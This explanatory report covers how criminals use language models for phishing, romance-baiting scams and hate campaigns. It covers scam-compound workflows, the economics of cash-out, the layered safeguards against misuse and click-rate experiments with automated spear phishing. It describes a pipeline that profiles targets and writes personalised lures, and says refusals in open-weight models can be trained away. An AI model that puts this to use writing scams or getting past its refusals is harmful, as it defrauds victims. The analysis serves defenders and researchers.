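# AI-written scam dialogue, phishing and hate speech: how they work, how common they are and what limits them

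## How scams, phishing and hate campaigns work, and what a chatbot can write for them

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes replies to a user's text. A chatbot is an LLM set up for conversation. The ability that lets a chatbot draft a cover letter also lets it draft a fake invoice, carry on a fake romance or write insults against a religious group. People did all of this by hand long before LLMs existed, and the way they organised the work shows which parts a chatbot would and would not help with.

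Scams, phishing and hate campaigns use three kinds of text: single deceptive messages, long deceptive conversations, and hate speech posted in bulk. The first two are forms of social engineering, which means getting people to hand over money, access or information by deceiving them rather than by breaking into a machine. Hate speech need not deceive anyone, and its harm comes from what the posts say and how many there are.

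### The single message

Phishing messages pose as a trusted sender to get the reader to click, log in or pay. *Phishing attacks*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes scam emails or texts that link to malicious websites, which may install harmful software or trick visitors into giving up a password. A mass campaign goes to millions of inboxes. Spear phishing targets one company or person, and the attacker uses facts about them, often from public websites and social media, to make the message believable.

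*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024) divides phishing into five phases: finding targets, gathering information about them, writing the emails, sending them, and checking the results to improve the next batch. Attackers used to have to choose between mass email, which cost almost nothing but which nearly everyone ignored, and spear phishing, which worked much better but required someone to research and write for each recipient. An LLM can do both the research and the writing, so it could bring the cost of a personal message down towards that of a mass one. The usual measure of success is the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link in a message.

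A phishing email is not hard to write. It has to be short, plausible and in the right language, and the writer doesn't have to plan for a reply.

### The long conversation

Other frauds work only if the victim writes back. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, describes a common one from buy-and-sell sites such as Facebook Marketplace. A seller lists an item for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance through a payment app, and never delivers. The seller steals only the fee, which was $70 for a set of patio furniture in Squire's test version. The buyer may offer to collect the item, ask for a phone number, or say that paying a stranger feels wrong, and the seller needs an answer each time. Impersonation scams, where the writer poses as a tax office or bank, also depend on keeping the victim talking, though they tend to be shorter and to rely on urgency and threats.

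The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists 2025 losses of $8.6 billion to investment fraud, $929 million to confidence and romance fraud, $797.9 million to government impersonation and $503 million to non-payment and non-delivery. These figures cover the crimes whether a person or an AI wrote the messages.

According to Squire, the cost of labour has held such fraud back. A scam that earns a few dollars at a time is profitable only at scale, which requires many people to talk to the victims. Criminal syndicates have found these people partly by force, and run scams as an industry from guarded sites called scam compounds, which are often staffed by trafficked workers.

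The compounds' best-known scam is romance-baiting, in which scammers build affection and trust over weeks of messages and then steer the victim into a fake investment. Its older name, pig butchering, comes from the scammers' own talk of fattening a victim before the slaughter. INTERPOL (2024) asked police and the press to drop that name because it shames victims and deters them from coming forward.

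### Hook, Line and Sinker

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how scam work is divided. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level scammers who had survived trafficking, along with five victims. They describe three stages of the work.

In the Hook, operators contact as many people as they can, through "wrong number" texts or through dating and social media profiles registered with purchased identities. At this stage, they need to write quickly and in volume more than they need to be charming. They then sort the people who reply. One survivor said the team wanted to learn each person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few exchanges. Operators drop people who have little money, answer rarely or keep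 voicing doubts, because the next stage takes too much effort to waste on them. They encourage the rest to move to an encrypted app, supposedly for privacy, where the original platform's checks can't reach the conversation.

The Line lasts weeks or months. The operator writes every day, mirrors the victim's interests and values, tells an invented life story and slowly brings up investing, as a kind of mentorship. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, chosen because most men would not ask about the details. The writing is hard because the operator has to keep the story straight, remember what the victim said last week and sound warm, possibly in a foreign language, while managing dozens of other conversations at once. Playbooks help with some of this. A survivor from a compound in Myawaddy, Myanmar, described scripts to copy and paste, plus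 training in how to give the target "emotional value".

Once the victim trusts the operator, the workers must pass the case up to senior staff, who run the Sinker. They bring the victim onto a fake trading platform, display false gains, often allow a small real withdrawal early on, and press for larger sums. A victim who later tries to withdraw money runs into invented fees, frozen accounts or "system errors". The person typing has to improvise, recognize hesitation, and coordinate with whoever runs the platform and launders the proceeds.

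In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and the Line. These jobs are repetitive, scripted and almost entirely text, so they are the obvious ones to give to an LLM. The Sinker is short but determines whether the scam succeeds, and insiders consistently called its tasks too critical to automate. Researchers cannot ethically imitate the Sinker, so experiments instead measure a compliance rate, the share of people who do what a conversation partner asks, such as installing a harmless app.

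### Hate speech, and why it is harder to define than fraud

Most researchers start from the definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, which covers any kind of communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or another identity factor. It includes images, memes and gestures as well as words, but not comments about states, public officials, religious leaders or tenets of faith. The UN says that this is not a legal definition, that international human rights law has no universal one, and that its own wording is broader than the incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence that the law prohibits.

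A hate campaign is a coordinated effort to flood a person, group or forum with hate speech. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites the 19,253 anti-Semitic tweets sent to journalists during the 2016 US presidential campaign, and the organised raids on the streaming site Twitch, where 98% of the messages in one study attacked people's identity. These messages are even easier to write than phishing emails because nobody has to believe or answer them. A campaign needs many messages, varied enough that a filter cannot simply delete copies.

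Fraud has a much firmer definition. Under section 2 of the UK's *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or to cause someone a loss. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. It can concern the speaker's own state of mind, so on a plain reading, falsely declaring love to get money qualifies. Whether the furniture arrived or the trading platform exists is a question of fact, but usually the text alone is not enough to answer it. Heiding and colleagues write that the only real difference between a phishing email and a legitimate one is the intention behind it.

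People can read the full text of a post and still disagree about whether it is hate speech. A slur can be an attack, a word that members of a group have reclaimed, or a quotation in a post that argues against it. No later event settles which it is, whereas a fraud is confirmed when the goods never arrive. The UN definition covers posts that mock believers but not posts that mock their doctrine, and many posts do some of both.

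Both people and LLMs disagree about what counts as hate speech. Shen and colleagues had specialists label thousands of LLM outputs as hateful or not, with a third person breaking ties. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the specialists scored 0.846 overall but only 0.610 on text from Meta's OPT, an older model. When Shen and colleagues chose hate speech detectors to test, they kept only four of the seven most downloaded on a popular model-sharing site, because the others used different definitions of hate speech. *xList-Hate* (2026) reviews evidence that LLMs often disagree markedly about the same content, and that human verdicts vary with the annotator's background and group membership. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four LLM classifiers that each scored above 0.95 on HateCheck, a standard test set, and found that they still treated target groups unequally.

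How each kind of content is defined matters for counting it as well as for deleting it. Prevalence is the share of a given kind of message, scam or post that AI wrote, and it means little until the people counting agree on what to include in that kind.

### How an LLM writes its side of a conversation

An LLM writes text by repeatedly calculating which piece of a word is likely to come next, based on everything written so far, and adding one. The likelihoods come from training. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, developers first run enormous numbers of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections, called weights, whenever the output is wrong. In a second phase, called post-training, they reward the answers people prefer and penalise the others, which turns a program that continues text into one that follows instructions.

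An LLM continues text using patterns learned in training, and this gives a scammer most of what they would want. A developer can put a block of instructions, the system prompt, ahead of the conversation. If it describes a character, every reply continues from that description, so the LLM tends to stay in character. It can translate and change tone because its training text contains many languages and every register from legal notices to love letters. It can also sound warm because, as Gressel and colleagues write, it has no genuine emotions but has absorbed from fiction, dialogue and supportive exchanges the patterns of language that people associate with empathy and trust.

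A model on its own is still bad at keeping up a long correspondence. It can process only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, so the first days of the conversation eventually drop out. It doesn't track the time between messages, and it never writes first. It replies instantly, in long and flawless paragraphs, which is not how people text. Gressel and colleagues found that they could not simply connect a participant to a chatbot for their own experiment, so they built extra software to handle memory, timing and the restarting of lapsed conversations. The term "agent" describes an LLM connected to memory and tools in this way, so that it can carry on a task such as a week of messages without a person directing each step. An ordinary chatbot is enough to write a phishing email or a hateful post.

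### Where someone can stop it

Between a request to a model and harm to a person there are several places to intervene, and different organisations control them.

The earliest safeguard is the model's training. Developers use post-training to teach a model to refuse some requests. Refusal depends on what the request contains, and a request to be friendly to a stranger looks harmless. The next safeguard is the moderation classifier, a separate program that labels text as harmful or not. A provider can run one on users' messages, the model's replies, or both. The classifier has the same difficulty with the Line stage, where most individual messages are kind.

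The provider, the company that runs the model as a service, can also look beyond single messages to see which account is writing and whether one customer is sending romantic messages to forty people. It can close accounts, and some companies publish threat reports, which describe misuse they found and stopped on their own services.

The text then has to reach its target. Email services, dating apps and social networks can remove accounts and filter messages, whether a person or a program wrote them. The NCSC, for instance, recommends that organisations set up DMARC, a standard that makes it harder to send email that appears to come from someone else's domain. The last chance to stop a scam is at the payment, which a bank, payment app or cryptocurrency exchange can delay or block. Hate speech usually involves no payment, so its targets don't have this protection.

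No single safeguard needs to be perfect if the others are in place. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* described developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. The NCSC similarly advises companies to combine several defences against phishing, and warns them against relying too heavily on staff to spot malicious emails.

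The early defences in this chain are weaker for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. When a scammer runs one on their own computer, no provider checks the account or reads the traffic, and the maker cannot withdraw the copy. A moderation classifier runs only if the user installs one. Any refusals the maker trained into the model are still there, but the user can weaken them with further training. The scammer also loses little quality, since the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Some people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which could in principle run its own checks. Otherwise the remaining defences are the platform that carries the message, the person who reads it and, for a scam, the payment stage.

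## Three views of how much AI changes fraud and abuse

Most researchers agree on how these crimes work but disagree about what was holding criminals back, and so about what happens when AI takes over the writing. Some think the main limit was the cost of having people talk to victims, which AI removes. Others think the main limits were getting accounts, reaching people, finding the few who will pay and moving the money, so they see AI as one more productivity tool. A third group points out that banks, platforms and potential victims can use the same models as the scammers. Some researchers hold parts of more than one view.

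### Talking to victims was the expensive part

The reasoning behind this view is older than chatbots. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research distinguished scalable attacks, whose cost barely depends on how many people the attacker goes after, from targeted attacks, which take effort for every victim. Scalable attacks reach far more people. A targeted attacker can make up for that only by picking people who have much more to steal than average, and must be able to identify them.

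An attack is profitable on average when the chance of success multiplied by the amount taken is greater than the cost per target. Suppose a con works on one target in a hundred. If each attempt costs $20 in labor, the scammer has to take more than $2,000 from each victim to make a profit. If software does the same work for 20 cents, that amount falls to $20. On this view, ordinary people were safe from elaborate cons mainly because targeting them wasn't profitable.

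In 2024, Heiding and colleagues predicted that LLMs would cause a "vast increase" in believable, personalised phishing by making personal emails as cheap as mass ones. They also expected models to write better phishing emails than people within a few years. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported that fully automated emails drew about as many clicks as expert-written ones, and calculated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. They cite an earlier simulation which suggested that phishing paid so badly that only people with a strong taste for risk would take it up. If that was right, cheaper phishing could attract criminals who had avoided it, as well as leading existing phishers to do more.

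In *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc.*, an interview with the finance writer Patrick McKenzie on the podcast Complex Systems, the software engineer Manish Goregaokar argues that LLMs make longer cons practical against more people. Goregaokar describes a fake company that puts a programmer through several rounds of job interviews and asks for a signature on a confidentiality agreement. The signing page steals the programmer's email login. The programmer suspects nothing, because not getting a job is normal, and the attacker reads the mail for months, waiting for a good moment to use it. Goregaokar says the scheme could be run without an LLM, but paying people to build the website, hold the interviews and read the mail used to make it too expensive to use on most programmers. A version of it hit at least five people in the community around the programming language Rust within days of Goregaokar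 publishing the idea.

Gressel and colleagues make the strongest prediction about scam conversations, writing that several trends point to the "inevitability of full automation". A syndicate that replaces its typists with software saves on labour, can run more conversations in more languages, and has no building for the police to raid. It may also win more trust from victims. The researchers expect syndicates to copy rivals whose profits rise, as legitimate companies do, and raids on scam compounds to make forced labour less reliable. They also report that automation of the Hook and the early part of the Line had already increased over the previous year.

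They expect senior staff to keep handling the Sinker, when the victim hands over the money, which is a large exception to their forecast. The forecast also hadn't come true when they did their interviews. No insider reported a fully automated Line, and the main reason they gave was that trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model. *The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, extended the argument to other scams that depend on a long text exchange, such as fake family emergencies and sextortion. Mirsky, one of the researchers, calls the growth in scale and quality "a dangerous trend that has received remarkably little attention".

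### Getting the money out is the hard part

Security economists were already asking in 2011 why online crime wasn't much worse, since many people had weak passwords and poor defences, yet most of them went unharmed each year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Herley, argues that a mass attacker has to make a profit across everyone attacked, including the people who don't fall for the trick. Knowing the name of someone's dog might open the occasional bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) added that profit depends on telling likely payers from everyone else.

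*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) makes the most detailed argument about money. It begins with Regulation E, an American banking rule that limits a customer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50. If a thief with only a password could send money untraceably and irreversibly, any customer could do the same with their own money, report a theft and collect a refund from the bank. Banks can't allow that, so Florêncio and Herley conclude that banks must be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password.

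Thieves get round this with money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on, often believing they have a real job. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief uses a stolen password to send $9,000 to a mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 onwards by an irreversible method, such as Western Union. When the victim notices, the bank refunds the $9,000 and takes it back from the mule. The thief's $8,100 therefore comes out of the mule's own money, and the thief needs a new mule for almost every transfer.

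Stolen passwords far outnumbered mules. Florêncio and Herley cite a Cisco estimate that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for each available mule. Researchers who watched a single network of infected computers found 8,310 stolen banking passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, using them all would require about 300,000 mules. Prices also reflected the shortage of mules. Criminals offered logins for sale at no more than about 5% of the money in the accounts, so at least 95% of the value went to whoever could empty them. Florêncio and Herley's related paper *Phishing and Money Mules* concludes that recruiting mules "appears the true bottleneck in online fraud".

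If that still holds, an LLM that writes better phishing emails mostly gives criminals more stolen passwords, which they already had too many of. But there are good reasons to doubt that the argument applies to the scams AI is best suited to. Florêncio and Herley limited it to stolen passwords and American consumer accounts. In romance-baiting and marketplace fraud, victims send the money themselves. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) explains that these payments look legitimate to the bank because customers are using their own devices and passwords. It cites a US Senate investigation which found that the three largest banks behind the payment network Zelle reimbursed victims of such scams only 12% of the time in 2023. A payment that the bank is unlikely to refund is much closer to the irreversible transfer that password thieves couldn't get.

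Scammers still commonly use mules to collect these payments, so the bottleneck remains. But they usually recruit mules with a fake job offer or a romance, and an LLM can write both. Cryptocurrency is another way around the bottleneck. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion through scam-linked cryptocurrency accounts in four years. On Complex Systems, McKenzie says that banks don't necessarily aim to catch every illegal payment. They try to make crime harder and force criminals to identify themselves or an accomplice, which pushes scammers towards gift cards and cryptocurrency. Moving money clearly costs the large syndicates something, but they have still grown very large.

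The modern case for seeing AI as a productivity tool comes from criminologists and computer scientists. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) treat cybercrime as a collection of small start-ups with little money for research. They drew on more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years, and compared their findings with two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents let one person do the work of a crime gang. In "Vibercrime", chatbots help with coding and basic administration, while the business of crime stays much the same.

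Hughes and colleagues found little disruption from AI. Most cybercriminals already rely on ready-made scripts, templates and code, so a machine that writes new ones helps them less than outsiders imagine. A key barrier to growth, the researchers argue, is the difficulty of automating the "boring" work of administration, cashing out and dealing with customers, all of which police and companies try to make harder. They also argue that experiments in a well-equipped laboratory are a poor guide to what criminals find worthwhile, and that security companies have an incentive to present a few trials of a new tool as a major trend.

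Hughes and colleagues are much less sceptical about scams than about hacking. They found that AI had its main effect on work that was already highly automated, including social media bots and some romance scams, and they list writing approach emails among the areas of disruptive adoption. They chose to study hobbyists and small traders on underground forums and left out the organised crime groups that run scam compounds. Gressel and colleagues studied different criminals, so the two teams' results contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

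Another forum study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), searched discussions of fraud on the dark-web forum Dread for 32 AI-related expressions. The matches clustered in the early stages of fraud, well before anyone collects money, but they made up only 0.17% of the discussion at the stage concerned with technique. This is consistent with AI helping with the easy parts of fraud, but forum posts are an uncertain measure of use, because someone who asks a chatbot to fix the grammar in a message has no particular reason to post about it.

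At a security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber, who works on disrupting criminals at TD Bank, described the same pattern inside the compounds. *The AI Fraud Factory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that he showed software with daily contact targets, a record of each victim's progress towards payment, and suggested replies. Huber said the tools don't automate the scam but "help some poor person do the scamming". This fits the idea of AI as a productivity tool, but it would also fit the early stages of the replacement that Gressel and colleagues predict, since fewer workers could then handle the same number of victims.

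The cash-out argument is weak for hate speech, because a hate campaign has no money to move. Its organisers still need accounts and platforms to deliver their posts, but after that they face no limit comparable to the shortage of money mules.

### Defenders have the same models

OpenAI supported the more hopeful view with an estimate in an October 2025 threat report that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others were using it for scams. A person who gets a strange message can paste it into a chatbot and ask whether it is genuine. This could help a good deal in romance-baiting, where the scammer tries to isolate the victim from anyone who might object.

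The estimate is weak evidence that AI helps potential victims more than scammers, because it counts uses without weighing their effects. One person may ask about an obvious fake they were going to delete anyway, while one scammer's request may produce a message for hundreds of people. *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for fake romances, investment advice, gambling bonuses and threats from invented police officers. OpenAI can count only the scams it recognises, and many scam messages look like ordinary friendly chat. The figure also covers only ChatGPT, so it leaves out scammers who run open-weight models on their own computers.

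Defenders can also use generative AI proactively. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) describes how people who protect online platforms hope to use it to find harmful content at scale, investigate the people behind it, answer it with persuasive counterarguments, support users, and spare human moderators some of the worst material. The paper covers hate and harassment as well as scams. These are plans, so they show where defenders see opportunities more than how well the tools work.

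Some defenders also use chatbots for scambaiting, posing as a victim to keep a scammer talking. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* treats this as a strategic contest, since both sides increasingly use AI agents. If the scammer tells the chatbot where to send money, the bank learns of a mule account, the resource that Florêncio and Herley thought was scarcest for scammers.

Researchers who worry about AI phishing also take this possibility seriously. In a 2026 paper, Heiding and colleagues tested models as phishing detectors, and the best one caught nearly every phishing email without flagging a genuine one. They suggest that if LLMs are good at both attack and defence, the result may be an "AI arms race" in which defenders can keep up.

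The main objection comes from the 2024 article by Heiding and colleagues. They accept that AI helps attackers and defenders about equally at tasks such as spotting malicious network traffic. But they think attackers gain far more when the target is a person because, unlike software, "the human brain cannot be patched". They also found that models were more than twice as likely to spot a phishing email when the question mentioned suspicion. This is a problem for OpenAI's example of the cautious user, because people who already have doubts will ask the right question, but a victim who trusts the sender has no reason to ask anything. The case for defence is stronger for email services and platforms than for individuals with a chatbot, because a filter can check every message whether or not the victim has doubts.

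### Where the three views part

The table shows what should happen if each view is right. Few of these researchers make predictions about every relevant question, so the entries are based partly on their forecasts and partly on what follows from their arguments.

| | AI removes the labour limit | Accounts and cash-out remain the limit | Defenders gain at least as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rates | Automated personal messages do as well as expert-written ones, or better | May rise, but many of the extra clicks earn nothing | May rise in tests, but fewer messages reach people outside them |
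| Costs | The cost of each personal message or conversation collapses | Writing gets cheaper, while mules and accounts do not | Fall for attackers and defenders alike |
| Criminal behaviour | Elaborate cons reach ordinary people, and software replaces most compound workers | The same groups run the same schemes with better tools | Scammers move to people and channels without AI protection |
| Losses | Rise steeply | Rise only as fast as criminals can move money | Level off or fall where defences are common |

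Click-rate experiments alone aren't enough to decide between these views. Someone who thinks cash-out is the bottleneck can accept that AI writes excellent phishing emails and still expect losses to change very little. Evidence that criminals collect more money after adopting AI, with no new way of moving it, would count against that view.

Staffing would be more informative. If chatbots are cheaper than forced labour and bring in as much money, syndicates should start to use fewer people on the Hook and the Line without earning less. If they keep recruiting typists and just give them better software, either the models are still too expensive or people are doing something the models can't.

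Prices in criminal markets could also help test these views. If AI produces many more willing victims and stolen logins while money mules stay scarce, mules should be able to demand larger commissions, and logins should get even cheaper. If AI turns out to be good at recruiting mules, commissions should fall instead, and the older argument about bottlenecks would be much weaker.

Defence depends mainly on who gets the warning. Millions of checks by careful people would do little to reduce losses if the people who lose their savings never check, or if they ask and then ignore the answer. A useful test would compare how much money similar people lose with and without protection.

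Little of this information is public. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* that fraudsters hide what they do, and that reports of AI-enabled crime often leave out which model the criminals used and how well existing defences worked. For *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the institute worked with police and policy experts to test models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Such tests can measure how much a model helps a would-be fraudster, but they can't show whether the fraudster then finds a victim and gets paid.

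## Whether people fall for AI-written phishing more often

Researchers have measured click rates more thoroughly than anything else in this debate. Many universities and companies already send staff fake phishing emails as training, so researchers can easily add some written by an LLM. The experiments mostly show that emails using facts about the recipient get more clicks than generic ones, and that LLMs can write them automatically. There is much less support in these experiments for the claim that AI writes better phishing emails than people do.

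### From an email address to a click

An automated spear-phishing system starts with a list of names or email addresses. For each one, it searches the web and downloads a few pages, such as a staff profile or a personal website. An LLM picks out the parts about the target and condenses them into a short profile. An LLM then uses the profile to write an email on a subject the person might care about, from a plausible invented sender.

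Each email contains a link unique to its recipient, which lets the sender count clicks. In an experiment, the link opens a harmless page that explains the study.

The research step fails if the person has left little trace online or if the system confuses them with somebody else. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, found public information for only 4,010 of the 7,741 people on their list. The tool in Heiding and colleagues' 2026 paper had an easier task because the volunteers had supplied their university and field of work. It produced an accurate and sufficiently detailed profile for 88% of them, found the right person but little useful information for 8%, and described the wrong person for 4%.

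### The experiment in Braunschweig

Czybik and colleagues (USENIX Security conference, 2026) ran the largest test of personalised LLM phishing so far. The 7,741 recipients were researchers, administrators, technicians and student employees at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The team collected addresses from public web pages, as an outside attacker would, and guessed others from common names.

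When a search found nothing about someone, the researchers could only send them a generic email, chosen at random from one written by a person and one written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most people with public information got a personalised email from the automated system, which used small open-weight models on the team's own hardware. To compare similar people, the researchers also randomly picked 100 people with public information to get a personalised email from a human expert and 600 to get one of the generic emails.

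The table gives clicks as a share of the emails that were delivered.

| Email | Recipients | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by LLM | With public information | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by a person | With public information | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by LLM | With public information | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, by a person | With public information | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
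| Generic, by LLM | Without public information | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% |
| Generic, by a person | Without public information | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% |

The paper's headline click rate for the LLM's personalised emails is 10.0% of emails sent. It also reports that personalisation multiplied click rates by 2.74, which matches the rate for all personalised emails (10.8%) divided by the rate for all generic ones (3.9%).

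The figure of 2.74 is too high as a measure of what the LLM added. It includes the human expert's emails as well as the LLM's. It also compares different kinds of people, because those without public information got only generic emails and clicked on them less often than people with public information did. Among people with public information, 5.9% clicked on a generic email and 10.4% clicked on an LLM's personalised one, about 1.8 times the rate. That is still a large effect, and chance would not easily explain it.

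The experiment was part of the university's compulsory phishing training, which raised ethical questions because nobody gave individual consent or could withdraw. The elected staff council had insisted on anonymous click data so that no employee could get into trouble for clicking, which meant the researchers couldn't find and delete one person's result. Neither institution had an ethics board of the kind common in American universities, but data protection officers at both approved the project, as did the university's administration and security office. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four. Anyone who clicked saw a page about recognising phishing, and all the staff got an explanation at the end. The team has not released its code.

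A week before the first emails, the university told its staff that a phishing exercise was coming and that they should delete anything suspicious, which probably reduced the number of clicks. The university also let the emails past its spam filter, so the results measure how people respond to phishing emails that reach them.

### Who clicked

Czybik and colleagues found that recipients of personalised LLM emails clicked least often when the model had written a long profile of them. They divided the recipients into three groups of similar size by profile length, and the click rates were 12.7% for short profiles, 12.1% for medium ones and 6.3% for long ones. They had expected people with more information online to be easier to deceive.

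Personalisation seems to have roughly doubled the click rate among people with short and medium profiles, but added almost nothing among those with long ones. One possible explanation is that people with a large public presence are more careful. The generic emails give little sign of this, since they drew clicks from 5.5% of people with short profiles, 6.6% with medium ones and 5.5% with long ones. However, they drew only 32 clicks in total, which is too few to rule out a modest difference in caution.

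The researchers think the models made poor use of the extra material. They say that models given little information repeated the few facts they had, while models given more paraphrased and strayed from the subject. In the group with long profiles, 70% of emails shared almost none of the profile's most frequent words, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones. That difference is small compared with the halving of the click rate it is meant to explain. Well-known academics may also be used to ignoring invitations to conferences and collaborations, the system's usual subjects, because they get more genuine ones.

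If weak models were the reason long profiles seemed to protect people, better models could remove that protection. The researchers tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people and found that it wrote better profiles than their local models.

### Good writing and personal facts

The generic emails in Braunschweig did about equally well, with 4.1% of people overall clicking on the human-written one and 3.7% on GPT-4o's. The human-written email was a password-reset notice adapted from the university's earlier training, while GPT-4o's was an invitation to a survey about internal communication, so the difference in clicks doesn't reflect authorship alone. Still, the results don't suggest that an LLM's prose is especially persuasive.

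This result helps to separate fluency from personalisation, which people often conflate when they say AI makes phishing more convincing. A fluent email is grammatical and natural and has the right tone, while a personalised one has content that fits the recipient. The human-written notice was already fluent, so its language had no faults for an LLM to fix.

A criminal who writes poor German could gain a lot from an LLM, because it would bring their emails up to the standard of that notice. In Braunschweig, however, emails of that standard got about one click per 25 sent. To do much better, the sender needed to know something about the recipient, and the LLM helped mainly by finding and using such facts on its own.

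Adding the recipient's name to a phishing email does not necessarily make it more effective. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing*, studied fake phishing emails sent to about 9,000 employees of a large American public university over 11 months of 2023. "Lateral" phishing comes from inside an organisation, usually through a hijacked account. GPT-4 wrote all of the November emails, two of which appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor and asked for holiday party ideas. The version that greeted people by their first name had a click rate of 20.1%, compared with 25.6% for the version that began "Hi Team".

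A third GPT-4 email announced new food options on campus and seemed to come from an unfamiliar university account. Only 4.0% of recipients clicked on it. The same model wrote all three emails, presumably about equally well, and the large difference in click rates was between the request that seemed to come from a boss and the food announcement. To impersonate a boss, an attacker has to know who supervises whom, which a web search may not reveal.

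In a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Maroni (2026) also found that personalised LLM emails got substantially more clicks than a generic one, even among technically aware people. Getting the name right was essential for an email to stay credible, and a relevant topic was decisive in getting people to engage. This is compatible with the "Hi Team" result, since a wrong name can expose an email as a scam even if a correct one doesn't make an irrelevant email interesting.

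The volunteers in the 2026 paper by Heiding and colleagues gave similar reasons. About 40% of those who got AI-written emails said the personal content made them trust the message more, compared with about 20% of those who got emails written by human experts and nobody in the control group. Volunteers found the presentation of the AI and expert emails equally trustworthy. The percentages are rough because the researchers sorted the answers into categories together, without the independent double-checking used in formal studies of free-text answers.

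### Why 12% against 54% doesn't show that AI beats people

That experiment, run in 2024, produced the most widely quoted numbers in the field. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect "targeted marketing emails", and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. In the control group, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched, wrote and sent by itself, and 56% when people could correct the AI's work first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the AI emails.

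The AI emails' click rate was more than four times the control group's, which shows that targeted phishing works better than spam. That was well known before LLMs existed. The control group got a single message adapted from real spam, which advertised a research workshop with a fee and contained nothing about the recipient. The AI emails differed from it in their author, their offer, their use of personal facts and the care put into persuading the reader, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The control group would still have clicked at 12% if equally personal emails written by a person had got 80%, so the comparison doesn't show whether AI writes more effective phishing than people do.

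Only the comparison with the human experts' messages tests whether AI beats people, and the result was a tie. Only 24 people received the experts' messages, so the true click rate for those messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

The experts sent everyone the same email, in which a researcher at a top university offered places on a multidisciplinary project, while the AI system wrote to each person about their own work and interests. The tie is therefore between personalized AI emails and a single human-written email that happened to suit its audience. Heiding and colleagues expect the single email would do much worse with a more varied group, which is a fair argument for automation at scale. But it doesn't tell us how the AI would compare with an expert who wrote to each person separately.

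A formatting mistake may have helped the experts. In 11 of their emails, it turned most of the closing text into one large link. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked, compared with five of the other 13. These groups are too small to tell whether the mistake made any difference.

Human help added little to the AI's emails. The researchers corrected the background research in 8% of cases and the text in 48%, but most of the text edits changed only a word or two. The two-percentage-point advantage over full automation is less than one person in groups of this size.

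The Braunschweig experiment is a better comparison of human and AI writing. The human writer, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, used the same kind of public information and the same invented senders as the models. With five minutes to read and two minutes to write for each target, the researcher had a success rate of 24.2%, more than twice the LLM's 10.4%. Only 99 of the researcher's emails arrived, so the true rate could be from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above the LLM's rate.

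The two experiments made different comparisons, which helps reconcile their results. Heiding and colleagues compared a leading commercial model with the same email sent to every recipient. Czybik and colleagues compared small local models, chosen partly for privacy, with an expert who wrote to each person individually. Neither team tested the strongest AI against the strongest human effort, and both used models that are now well behind the best available. Their results are better evidence of what an attacker could already do than of the most an attacker could do today.

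### How the evidence developed

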